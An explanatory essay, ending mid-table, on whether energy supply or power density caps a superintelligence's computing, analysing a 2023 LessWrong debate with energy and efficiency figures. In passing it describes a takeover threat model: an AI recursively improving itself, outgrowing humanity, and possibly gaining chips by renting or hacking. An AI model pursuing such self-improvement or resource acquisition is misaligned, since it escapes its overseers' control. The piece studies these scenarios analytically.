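# Does total energy supply or power density limit the computing power of a superintelligence?

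## The question and the quantities it turns on

Every computer draws power and releases it as heat, so the amount of power a civilisation produces must affect how much computing it can do. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the most capable people at nearly every intellectual task. If the world's power stations supplied only computers, would their total output determine how much a superintelligence could compute?

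Answers differ enormously. In a 2023 exchange on the web forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka held that the output of a single power station would probably be enough to run a machine that could overpower humanity. Jacob Cannell doubted this, and held that with the chips available then, even the world's whole power supply could not support much more computation than all living human brains perform together. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that the computations would need far more energy than humanity can supply. The answers differ partly because people disagree about physics and engineering, and partly because they use one word for several quantities. Giving the quantities names and units makes it easier to tell these two causes apart.

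### Energy, power and operations

Energy is the capacity to do work or give off heat, and its unit is the joule. Power is the rate at which something produces or uses energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. For example, the human brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, a survey of energy flows in nature. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the brain runs at a little under 20 watts.

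A civilisation's total power supply is the rate at which it produces usable energy. Any figure for it needs to be labelled as either primary energy or electricity. Primary energy covers everything, including the petrol in cars and the gas in boilers. Electricity is a much smaller quantity and the only form of energy a chip can use.

The quantities in this subject range from a few watts to tens of trillions of watts, so people compare them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three are a factor of a thousand.

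Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, uses this unit throughout but warns that arithmetic speed alone isn't enough, because a computer also needs memory and must get data to the right place in time. Without these, its arithmetic units sit idle, and Carlsmith's understanding was that arithmetic often isn't the bottleneck.

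An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI needs, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The most common type is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first developed for drawing images.

### The identity, and one accelerator

The relation between power and computation fits on one line. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint on how much AI computing civilisations of different sizes could sustain, writes it as

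C = f × P × η

where C is computation in operations per second, P is total power supply in watts, f is the share of that power which goes to computing, and η (eta) is energy efficiency, the number of operations that one joule buys. The units work out: joules per second times operations per joule gives operations per second. For 2024 Sharma puts P at about 2 × 10¹³ watts of primary energy and the share of all datacentres at about 0.24%. That share sets the datacentres' electricity against all primary energy. Against electricity alone it would be several times larger, though the machines would be doing exactly the same work.

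Of the three factors, only η takes some care to work out. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, a current accelerator, at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and allots 40,000 of these GPUs to a 100-megawatt datacentre. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of everything else on the site, which works out to 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

That figure holds for 8-bit numbers only. A number with fewer bits is less precise and takes less circuitry to multiply, and neural networks tolerate a good deal of imprecision. With the power held at 2,500 watts, NVIDIA's ratings for the same GPU give:

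| Number format | Rated FLOP/s | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, for scientific simulation | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 4-bit, for training | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

Efficiency rises by a factor of about a thousand from top to bottom, on the same chip. A comparison of a scientific supercomputer with an AI datacentre in "FLOP/s" can be wrong by that much if it doesn't name the number format.

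The number of operations per joule also depends on how much of the equipment around the chip is counted. For the B300, an NVIDIA accelerator of the previous generation, the research firm SemiAnalysis lists 1,200 watts for the chip alone and 1,900 watts all-in. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the chip's 8-bit rate as 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which works out to 3.8 × 10¹² operations per joule for the chip alone and 2.4 × 10¹² all-in. These are all peak ratings, and real programs also use time and energy fetching data, sending network traffic and waiting. Sharma therefore uses a round 10¹² FLOP per joule for AI work in 2026, well below the peak figures. This is a sensible judgement rather than a measurement.

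The same distinction applies to a finite job, which requires a certain amount of energy and finishes sooner with more power. Sharma estimates that training one of the largest AI models of 2026 takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹² operations per joule, that requires 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 83 gigawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site would deliver that much energy in 35 days, and a 1-gigawatt site would deliver it in three and a half.

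### What "energy density" runs together

In physics, energy density is the energy stored per unit of volume, such as the joules in a litre of petrol. It matters a great deal for aircraft, which must carry their fuel. A datacentre draws its power from a grid or from nearby generators and stores almost no energy, so energy density in this sense does not affect the answer.

In arguments about computing, "energy density" usually means power density, which is the power used, and so the heat released, per unit of area or volume. Sometimes it means energy efficiency, the η of the identity. Published work also uses the term loosely. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, for example, uses "energy-density demand" for the brain's power per unit of mass, about 15 watts per kilogram.

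Cannell sets out his case at length in *Brain Efficiency*, which lists energy efficiency, in operations per joule, separately from spatial efficiency, in operations per cubic millimetre, and from speed, the delay before a task is finished. The first two are easy to confuse because multiplying operations per joule by watts per cubic millimetre gives operations per second per cubic millimetre. So if one computer does more than another in the same space, it may be wasting less energy, or it may be using more power.

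Power density figures also depend on the area used. *Brain Efficiency* calculates 1,000 watts per square metre for the brain by dividing 10 watts by 0.01 square metres. That area is closer to the brain's cross-section than to its surface area. A sphere with the volume of a human brain, about 1,200 cubic centimetres, has a surface area more than five times as large, which gives about 180 watts per square metre.

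Power density does not appear in the identity. C is the same whether 40,000 Rubin GPUs sit in one hall or are spread over ten, provided the total power and the operations per joule are the same. Density could still matter indirectly, in several ways. Longer wires use more energy per bit, which lowers η. Signals take longer to cross a larger machine, so a calculation whose steps depend on one another finishes later, even at the same number of operations per second. A larger site also costs more, because it needs more land, cable and pipe. Packing the hardware tightly avoids much of this, but only up to the density at which engineers can still remove the heat.

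Much of the dispute implicitly depends on one more way that power density can limit computation. The power a machine draws equals its power density times its volume. If something fixes the volume, as a skull does for a brain, then density limits the power and therefore the computation. Nothing comparable fixes the volume of a datacentre. Anyone who argues that power density limits a superintelligence therefore has to show that a larger machine would be worse, too expensive or impossible to build.

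### Upper bounds and binding constraints

"Limit" also has two meanings here. It can mean an upper bound, a level that output cannot exceed, even if it never comes close. It can also mean a binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the present level, so that more of it would raise output.

If a site has a 100-megawatt grid connection and 20,000 Rubin GPUs, the GPUs draw about 50 megawatts. The connection is an upper bound on the power the site can use, but a second connection would add no computation because the operator has no more GPUs to run. Chips are the binding constraint. If another 30,000 GPUs arrive, the operator can run only 40,000 of the 50,000, so power becomes the binding constraint even though the grid connection hasn't changed.

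One can't tell from the identity alone which factor is the binding constraint, because C is a product and doubling any factor doubles it. The answer depends on which factor people can raise, how fast and at what price. Sharma describes the gap between the computing that exists and the computing that the world's energy could support as overwhelmingly a problem of allocation, meaning that f is small. That is correct as arithmetic, but raising f requires people to make and install more computers to use the power.

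Total power supply sets an upper bound on computing power once η is known. For computers of the present kind, which erase bits as they work, η is itself capped by the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Neither bound shows what is holding computing back in a given year. Participants in the dispute tend to forget that a shortage of transformers or chips this year is also no evidence about what a superintelligence could eventually reach. When Stiefel and Coggan argue that the energy supply rules out superintelligence for the foreseeable future, their claim is about an upper bound, so news about datacentre construction could not establish it.

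### The brain as a unit

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so its power use can't be measured. Leaving aside arguments about current AI, the brain is the only working example of human-level general intelligence, so both sides use it as a reference computer.

The brain's power consumption is known well enough for this purpose, since a factor of two hardly matters here. *Brain Efficiency* uses a figure of 10 watts, Stiefel and Coggan give 12, *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 15, and Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives 20. Estimates that count only part of the brain's consumption are lower, such as the figure of about 3 watts for computing and communication in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026).

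The simplest estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second multiplies three numbers. The cortex has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another. According to *Brain Efficiency*, each handles a signal perhaps once every two seconds on average. Each signal is equivalent to between one and ten arithmetic operations. That gives between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The estimate should be higher if the branches of a nerve cell do their own computing before the signal goes out, or if slower chemical processes count as computation.

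Carlsmith asked how much computation would suffice to match what the brain can do, given the right software, which may be very hard to write. He did not claim that the brain carries out that many operations. After consulting more than thirty experts, he found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed, but stressed that neuroscience has no consensus. Others are more skeptical of such estimates. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites a figure of at least 10¹⁷ but cautions against taking the analogy with computers literally, and Stiefel and Coggan suspect that giving a nervous system a FLOPS rating may be a mismeasurement.

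A "brain-equivalent", enough computation to match one human brain, is thus a unit whose size is in dispute by four orders of magnitude even within Carlsmith's range. The effect on comparisons is drastic. For a Rubin GPU at its peak 8-bit rate and 2,500 watts:

| FLOP/s taken to match one brain | Brain-equivalents per GPU | Watts per brain-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1,750 | 1.4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 17.5 | 140 |
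| 10¹⁷ | 0.175 | 14,000 |

Compared with the brain, which runs on 20 watts, the accelerator is fourteen times as energy-efficient in the top row and about 700 times less efficient in the bottom row. People who agree on every fact about the hardware can therefore still disagree about whether silicon is less efficient than the brain.

The number of GPUs needed to match a brain also depends on memory. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes. Sharma puts the storage of the cortex at about 10¹⁵ bytes, while 10¹⁴ synapses at the 5 bits each that *Brain Efficiency* assumes would store about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. Just storing what one brain holds would therefore take roughly 200 to 3,500 GPUs, whichever row of the table is right about the arithmetic.

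## The argument from total supply and the reply to it

The exchange between Habryka and Cannell began with a comment on Cannell's post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which attacks a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who expects a superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. Habryka raised the subject of energy in that comment, and much of Cannell's reply makes sense only as part of his case against Yudkowsky.

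### The forecast Cannell was attacking

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain uses roughly half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for the same computation at the brain's temperature. Cannell rounds this factor from 5.7 orders of magnitude to six.

Yudkowsky argued from biology. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel of living cells, is more than 1.5 billion years old and may waste almost no energy. But a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again, which uses far more energy than the minimum needed. General intelligence is much younger than nerve cells, so Yudkowsky expected the brain's software to be poorly optimized too. He concluded that people could in principle build an AI that computes far more efficiently than a brain.

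Cannell treats this claim as the first step in Yudkowsky's forecast. As he reconstructs it, some team builds an AI a little smarter than people. The AI rewrites its own code, which makes it better at doing so, and repeats this until it can't improve the software any further. Then it invents much better hardware, which for Yudkowsky means nanotechnology of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, with tiny machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. At some point it becomes more intelligent than all of humanity. People on the forum call this "foom". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a follow-up to the first post, Cannell (2023) defines it as a jump from the capability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or not much longer.

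The speed matters because an AI that has only days can't wait for new chip factories. Cannell lists three other possible sources of gains: software that does far more with the same chips, far better chips from the existing factories, or an entirely new way of making hardware. If the brain already computes about as efficiently as conventional hardware can, as he had argued in *Brain Efficiency*, then better hardware would offer little. If the brain's way of learning is also close to the best available, better software would offer little too. He concludes that an AI has little or no room to improve itself in these ways. Other forum members disputed the physics within days, but his conclusion follows if the premises are true.

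Cannell still thought it obvious that AIs would become much smarter than people, mainly because they would run faster and use much more power. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example. He estimated that it had trained on more than 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, some 10,000 times faster than people live. He also called AI the dominant risk, though he put the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, compared with more than 50% for Yudkowsky.

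### Habryka's argument

Habryka did not contest Cannell's view of the brain in his opening comment. He argued that it made no difference, even if correct, because nobody has to build an AI the size of a brain or run it on a brain's power. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI can be the size of a factory, whether it runs on GPUs or on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way nerve cells work.
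2. The vast majority of the energy that humanity produces does not go to running human brains.
3. There are "easily 10-30 OOMs of improvement lying around" without any gain in density. ("OOM" is forum shorthand for an order of magnitude.)
4. Even on Cannell's own view of efficiency, the output of a single power station would probably be enough to run something that could disempower humanity.

Habryka concluded that he didn't understand "why energy density matters very much". He seems to have meant both power density and energy efficiency, since the post he was answering is mostly about efficiency. He saw more efficient hardware as only one of many ways to get AIs much smarter than people, along with huge datacentres, faster clock speeds and genetic engineering. If he is right, showing that the brain is efficient rules out only one of these routes.

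Nobody in the exchange disputed that an AI could be large. Cannell asked what kind of superintelligence Habryka had in mind that was "not already the size of a factory", since the computers that train leading models already fill large buildings.

The premise about energy is also sound, and another participant in the thread estimated the figures for the United States. At 20 watts each, 330 million brains use 6.6 gigawatts. The country uses about 3,300 gigawatts in total, including about 500 for the food system, so brains account for about 0.2% of the total.

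The claim about 10 to 30 orders of magnitude is much harder to assess, because Habryka did not state his baseline. The same 3,300 gigawatts is less than three orders of magnitude above what all American brains use together, and eleven above what one brain uses. Later in the thread he gave a narrower range, 10 to 20 orders of magnitude of energy and materials on the Earth's surface. The two ends of his first range differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so that range is better read as an expression of confidence than as an estimate.

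Another participant made a different objection, that someone would have to train the factory-sized brain. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ operations. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, a larger model needs proportionally more training data, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model 10,000 times larger would then take 10³⁶ operations. At Sharma's 10¹² operations per joule, training it would use the world's primary energy supply for about 1,600 years.

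This is a serious objection to a single enormous model. It doesn't affect a factory that runs 10,000 copies of one human-level model, because the copies need no further training. But the copies might be less capable than one mind of the same total size, and Habryka doesn't distinguish between the two in the comment.

### Cannell's reply

Cannell called the power station claim "wildly ridiculous" and asked to see the calculation behind it. He then offered his own, using figures from April 2023:

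1. A typical power station produces about 1 gigawatt, which could in theory feed a datacentre of roughly a million GPUs.
2. Nvidia then made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year. To supply such a site it would have to grow about tenfold, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, perhaps twofold.
3. The datacentre would probably cost more than $100 billion, and the models it produced would be proportionally more expensive to run.
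4. The result would be something like a GPT-5, which was then hypothetical, and even 100,000 copies of it would not be likely to overpower humanity.
5. Anyone who wonders why density matters should study how engineers design accelerators and datacentres, and how they cool them.

Cannell compared this site with Frontier, then the largest supercomputer on the official rankings, which had about 30,000 GPUs. He assumed that the computer that trained GPT-4 was about as large. The gigawatt site would use 50 to 100 times as much power as Frontier by his rough figures, but it would have only about 33 times as many GPUs. He allowed 1,000 watts per GPU, whereas NVIDIA now allots 2,500 watts to each Rubin GPU. At that rate, the same station could power 400,000 Rubin GPUs, each far faster than any chip from 2023.

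The figures for chips and money show that nobody could have built the site quickly in 2023. At 100,000 GPUs a year, it would have taken ten years of Nvidia's entire high-end output. If anything, the figures show that energy was plentiful, because one ordinary power station could have run all the high-end GPUs Nvidia made in a decade. Habryka had made a claim about the upper bound on what a given amount of power could support, and Cannell replied with the constraints that were binding that year.

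Cannell does directly contradict Habryka on whether 100,000 copies of a GPT-5 could overpower humanity. However, the answer depends on how capable each copy is and how well the copies work together, and none of the preceding arithmetic bears on either.

The advice to read about cooling is the only part of the reply about power density, and it contains no numbers. Cannell didn't explain why a million GPUs would have to be close together, or what would go wrong if they weren't. Another participant told him that readers learned nothing from this sort of comment and had no reason to believe him over Habryka. That criticism seems fair, though there may well be a good argument that density limits a superintelligence.

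### One power station and two very different answers

In the same comment, Cannell conceded that in the longer term one human-level mind can run on about 10 watts, as the brain does. A gigawatt could therefore support 100 million uploads, which are simulations of particular human brains, or as many AIs on neuromorphic hardware. He added that this was "very much part of my model".

Habryka thought this settled the matter. If one power station can run 100 million brains, it seemed to him that something much smarter than a person could run on a realistic amount of energy without any progress in hardware. Cannell answered that the figure assumed hardware as efficient as the brain, which nobody knew how to make and which would take "enormous hardware progress". If rumours about the size of GPT-4 were right, running even a fairly small number of copies of it on 2023 GPUs took a small cluster and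 about 10 kilowatts.

Elsewhere in the thread, Cannell supposed that ten GPUs drawing 10 kilowatts might match one brain. On that assumption, a 1-gigawatt station could run 100,000 brain-equivalents. If each needed only 10 watts, it could run 100 million. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from η, the number of operations per joule in the identity from the previous section. So "the output of one power station" corresponds to a definite amount of computing only when the hardware is specified. Habryka had combined the efficiency of the brain with the chips of the day, and Cannell was right to object. But Habryka's larger point still holds if the hardware improves later, and he thought it would: "We will probably get enormous hardware progress over the next few decades."

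Cannell gave his considered position on energy when someone asked him why an AI couldn't overcome any inefficiency by using more material and more power. He replied that it could, up to a point. Energy was not "an especially taut constraint" for early AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks), but it was for a superintelligence. His claim about early AGI is hard to dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forum member, had already pointed out to him that a cost of $2,000 a year for each human-level AI would be trivial compared with what such an AI could earn.

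The second half starts from the premises that intelligence is a form of computation and that computation takes energy. A superintelligence that can clearly overpower humanity has, "almost by definition", more intelligence than humanity. It therefore needs more computation than all human brains perform, and a corresponding amount of energy. Cannell put the requirement at ten billion brain-equivalents, a hundred times what his power station could run even on hardware as energy-efficient as the brain.

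The weak step is "almost by definition", because many small groups in history have overpowered much larger ones without having more total brainpower. Cannell accepted something close to this when a participant pressed him on it. He wrote that taking over the world would "probably require less", and that his figure was for an AI that outgrows humanity as a whole and then quickly invents a better kind of hardware. So the two men's claims about energy no longer directly conflict. One power station could be enough to run something dangerous, as Habryka held, and still be far too little for the superintelligence Cannell had in mind.

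### Chips, software and how much time there is

Habryka wrote that something much smarter than people would take one power station, or perhaps ten "if you are really stretching it", but that the central bottleneck was "GPU production, not energy in any relevant way". He also named algorithms as a bottleneck, and said energy consumption was not holding back progress on either GPU production or algorithms.

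Cannell replied that the cost of computing can't be neatly separated from its energy use. For decades, chips became both cheaper and more energy-efficient because manufacturers made transistors smaller. When transistors shrink more slowly, operators can still get more computing by installing more chips, but their power use rises almost in proportion. Cannell thought this was already happening. He wrote that the power consumption of GPUs was roughly doubling with each generation and could soon dominate the cost of operating them.

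This is his best argument for energy in the exchange, and it explains how energy supply could become a limit later even though it wasn't one in 2023. But the argument concerns operations per joule and the price of electricity, so it would apply equally to a datacentre with low power density, such as one spread thinly over a desert.

The two also disagreed about how soon the shrinking of transistors would stop mattering. Habryka thought that computation per dollar was the measure to watch, and that it did not depend on transistor size in particular. He offered to bet Cannell $1,000 at even odds that it would keep doubling faster than once every three years for the next six years, a more than fourfold improvement by 2029. Cannell was open to the bet but wanted to define the terms first, and it never took place. He later wrote that he should perhaps have accepted a narrow version, because Nvidia's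 new flagship, the H100, had risen in price about as much as in speed. One chip is weak evidence about a six-year trend, so this doesn't show who would have won.

Cannell's second answer to the argument about computation per dollar was that past improvements came from shrinking transistors, not from devoting ever more of the Earth's resources to chip factories. Building more factories can expand computing, but very slowly, and he regarded this as entirely compatible with the gradual future he expected.

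Cannell and Habryka were talking about different timescales. Cannell was attacking a scenario that unfolds in days, where total power supply is almost irrelevant because an AI can't use a power station's output without enough chips. Cannell, who ran one of the larger markets for renting out GPUs, didn't think an AI could buy chips fast enough to get even ten times as many, and he thought getting that many by renting or hacking was largely unrealistic. Habryka was asking what an AI could eventually become. Over decades there is time to build chips and power stations, so the resources that exist matter more than the ones already connected.

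Habryka pointed out that the physics of the brain is also hard to apply to the short timescale. An AI that improves itself on existing hardware can't change the thermodynamic efficiency of its chips. That requires new chips, and he doubted that changing semiconductor manufacturing would be among the first things a new AI did, unless it had nanotechnology. Cannell agreed that his own efficiency argument was mostly relevant to nanotechnology. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Yudkowsky if nanotechnology could easily produce computers six orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, with about the same energy, space and materials.

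Despite the tone of the thread, they agreed on several points by the end. Both expected AIs much smarter than people. Both thought that energy would not stop the first human-level AI, and that in 2023 anyone trying to build a gigawatt site would run short of chips before electricity. Cannell also accepted that, if people first agreed that nanotechnology offered no easy way to get much more computation per joule, the main crux for a fast takeoff was "the amount of slack in software and scaling laws".

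Slack in software is how much more an AI could achieve with the same number of operations if it had better algorithms. The identity C = f × P × η does not cover slack, because C counts operations whether or not they accomplish anything. If there is a lot of slack, an AI could become far more capable with the same chips and power supply, and neither total supply nor power density would prevent it.

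Cannell believed there was little room for more efficient algorithms. He thought neural networks are what efficient learning looks like, and that evolution arrived at much the same method in several unrelated groups of animals. A participant objected that it is usually easier to make a technology work at all than to make it efficient. ChatGPT, for example, uses billions of operations to do basic arithmetic and mostly gets it right, while people can hardly multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. This shows enormous waste, but people have known short, exact methods for arithmetic for centuries. Nobody has a comparable method for scientific research or long-term planning, so the example can't show how much computation an AI could save on those tasks.

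## How much computation the world's power could support

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at a little over 600 exajoules, where an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules. Dividing by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts, of primary energy.

The world's electricity can be measured at the power station or at the customer. Power stations generated 32,402 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.7 terawatts over the year, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours, or 3.3 terawatts, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Most of the difference is electricity lost in the lines or used by the power stations themselves.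 A datacentre on the grid can only use the electricity that reaches it, so the calculations below use 3.3 terawatts.

### Why 19 terawatts of fuel is not 19 terawatts of electricity

Sending all the world's fuel to power stations would not close the gap between 3.3 and 19 terawatts. Fossil fuels make up 86% of the total, and burning them releases heat, which no engine can turn entirely into electricity. An engine must release part of the heat it takes in to something cooler. The largest fraction it can convert is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 850 kelvin (about 580 °C) and surroundings at 300 kelvin, that fraction is 65%. Real steam plants convert around 40%, and the best gas plants about 60%.

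Combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels across all their uses, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). At that efficiency, power stations burning all 16 terawatts of fossil fuel would produce about 5.4 terawatts of electricity. Generously counting the remaining 2.7 terawatts of primary energy as electricity brings the total to about 8 terawatts. If every plant matched the best gas plants, the total would be a little over 12. The whole primary energy supply could therefore provide computers with perhaps 8 to 12 terawatts of electricity, but most of the power stations needed to convert it don't exist.

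### What datacentres use now

Datacentres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 1.7% of the world's electricity consumption. Much of the datacentres' electricity went to video, online shopping, banking and ordinary business software.

AI-focused datacentres used roughly 175 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 20 gigawatts and a little over a third of all datacentre use. This estimate is derived from two IEA figures. The IEA expects consumption at these datacentres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, reporting on the agency's World Energy Outlook 2026, puts the increase by 2030 at 350 terawatt-hours a year. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so 2025 consumption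 was about half the increase. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different IEA publications.

The agency also tracks large AI sites by satellite. In September 2026 it counted 93 of them with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. The sites averaged about 180 megawatts each, and the largest had a capacity of about 1 gigawatt.

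A datacentre's capacity is the most power it can draw, and its average use is lower. TRT Haber puts the capacity of all the world's datacentres at 120 gigawatts, more than double the 55 gigawatts they used on average in 2025. Comparing one site's capacity with the average consumption of all datacentres therefore overstates the site's relative size, possibly by a factor of two, though an error of that size hardly matters when the ratios run into the thousands.

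### From watts to operations per second

The Rubin GPU's peak efficiency is 7 × 10¹² operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10¹² with 16-bit numbers, including the energy used for cooling and everything else on the site. If real programs reach 40% of the peak, a plausible assumption for a well-run training job, a joule supports 2.8 × 10¹² operations with 8-bit numbers and 6.4 × 10¹¹ with 16-bit numbers. The table below uses Sharma's round figure of 10¹² operations per joule, which lies between the two. Its last column uses Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for one brain.

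| Power source | Power | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site, at capacity | 1 GW | 10²¹ | 1 million |
| AI-focused datacentres | 20 GW | 2 × 10²² | 20 million |
| All datacentres, if all did AI work | 55 GW | 5.5 × 10²² | 55 million |
| World electricity | 3.3 TW | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 billion |
| All primary energy, turned into electricity | 8–12 TW | about 10²⁵ | 8–12 billion |

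Given Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, every entry in the last column could be up to a hundred times larger or smaller.

Cannell claimed that the world's power supply could not support much more computation than all living human brains perform. This was correct on his 2023 assumption that matching one brain took about 10 kilowatts of GPUs. The world's electricity would then have run only some 300 million brain-equivalents, compared with about 8.1 billion people. The claim still holds for current chips on the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain. At that rate, all living brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second, and the world's electricity could support about 40% of that. The claim fails at the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ operations per second, because the same electricity would run 330 billion brain-equivalents, about 40 for every person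 alive.

### Headroom, and what it is measured from

Headroom is the ratio of the world's power supply to whatever it is compared with. The next table compares only watts, so it needs no estimate of how much computation a brain does.

| Baseline | Power | World electricity is larger by | In orders of magnitude | All primary energy is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human brains | 160 GW | 20 | 1.3 | 120 |
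| All datacentres | 55 GW | 60 | 1.8 | 340 |
| AI-focused datacentres | 20 GW | 160 | 2.2 | 950 |
| Largest AI site | 1 GW | 3,300 | 3.5 | 19,000 |
| One human brain | 20 W | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 11.2 | 10¹² |

The electricity supply is the same in every row, but the headroom ranges from a factor of 20 to more than a hundred billion, depending on the baseline. Much of the disagreement between Habryka and Cannell comes from their choice of baseline, and neither was wrong about the world's energy. Habryka was thinking of an AI that starts near the level of one person and grows to the size of a factory, so he used one brain as his baseline and saw about eleven orders of magnitude of room. Cannell used all human brains together because he was thinking of an AI that outgrows humanity as a whole, and he saw little more than one order of magnitude.

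The two rows for brains compare watts used by different kinds of hardware, so they don't directly compare computation. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, fifty times Sharma's figure for AI chips. The world's electricity is 20 times what all brains use, but on hardware fifty times less efficient it supports only 20/50 of their computation, the 40% found above. On current chips, Cannell's small margin therefore disappears, while Habryka's shrinks only from eleven orders of magnitude to nine and a half.

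The datacentre rows are the useful ones for estimating how much larger today's AI could get, but exponential growth could use up that headroom quickly. According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused datacentres rose 50% in 2025. If that growth continued and the world's electricity supply stayed the same, AI would be using all of it in between twelve and thirteen years. The IEA projects that use will triple in five years, which is about 25% a year. At that rate, it would take 23 years.

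### Testing "10-30 OOMs"

If Habryka's 10 to 30 orders of magnitude referred to energy, the baseline can't have been an AI site's power use. Ten orders of magnitude above a 1-gigawatt site is 10¹⁹ watts, about half a million times the world's primary energy supply.

One brain works better as a baseline. A brain runs on 20 watts, and ten orders of magnitude more is 200 gigawatts, which is about 6% of the world's electricity and nearly four times what all datacentres use. A civilisation could supply that much power to one machine, but the machine would do ten billion times as much computation as a brain only if it were as energy-efficient as one. With current chips, ten billion brain-equivalents of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would take 10 terawatts, three times all the electricity people now consume. The existing supply could therefore support the low end of Habryka's range if hardware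 becomes roughly as efficient as a brain, or if a brain needs much less computation than Carlsmith's middle figure.

The world's primary energy supply is twelve orders of magnitude greater than the power one brain uses, so increasing power use by another order of magnitude would require new sources of energy.

At the high end, thirty orders of magnitude above the brain's 20 watts is 2 × 10³¹ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this would take the full output of about 50,000 Suns. The upper end of Habryka's later, narrower range of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude is also too high if it refers to a continuous supply. Twenty orders of magnitude above one brain is 2 × 10²¹ watts, more than 10,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

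A more charitable reading is that Habryka meant all improvements combined, including better chips and better software. Gains of different kinds multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Going from a 1-gigawatt site to all the world's electricity would add 3.5 orders of magnitude. Sharma calculates that 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per joule would be at or beyond the thermodynamic limit for ordinary room-temperature computing, so better chips of the present kind could add at most six or seven more. The total is about ten, even with a present-day AI site as the baseline, so the low end of the range holds on this reading too.

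The high end would need another twenty orders of magnitude from software. Thermodynamics does not rule this out. One of the largest training runs of 2026 takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the gain came from getting the same result with fewer operations, that run would need only about three million, which a home computer of the 1980s could perform in an hour or so. I know of no evidence that software has that much room for improvement.

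The charitable reading also doesn't fit Habryka's wording well, because he left out gains in density, and he seems to have counted energy efficiency as part of density. If so, better chips don't count towards his total, and even more of it has to come from software. But one power station was enough for his argument, and a gigawatt is already 50 million times the power of one brain.

### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

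Sharma has done the same calculation for much larger power supplies. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation commands energy on the scale of a planet, a Type II civilisation all the light of its star, and a Type III civilisation the light of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned this ranking into a continuous index, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Humanity uses 2 × 10¹³ watts of primary energy, which gives it a score of 0.73.

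Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale turns each of these levels into an amount of AI computing. The method is the identity C = f × P × η with η fixed at 10¹² operations per joule. Dividing the result by 10¹⁶ operations per second, Sharma's figure for one brain, gives the number of brain-equivalents. If all the power went to computing, the results would be:

| Civilisation | Power (W) | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
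|---|---|---|---|
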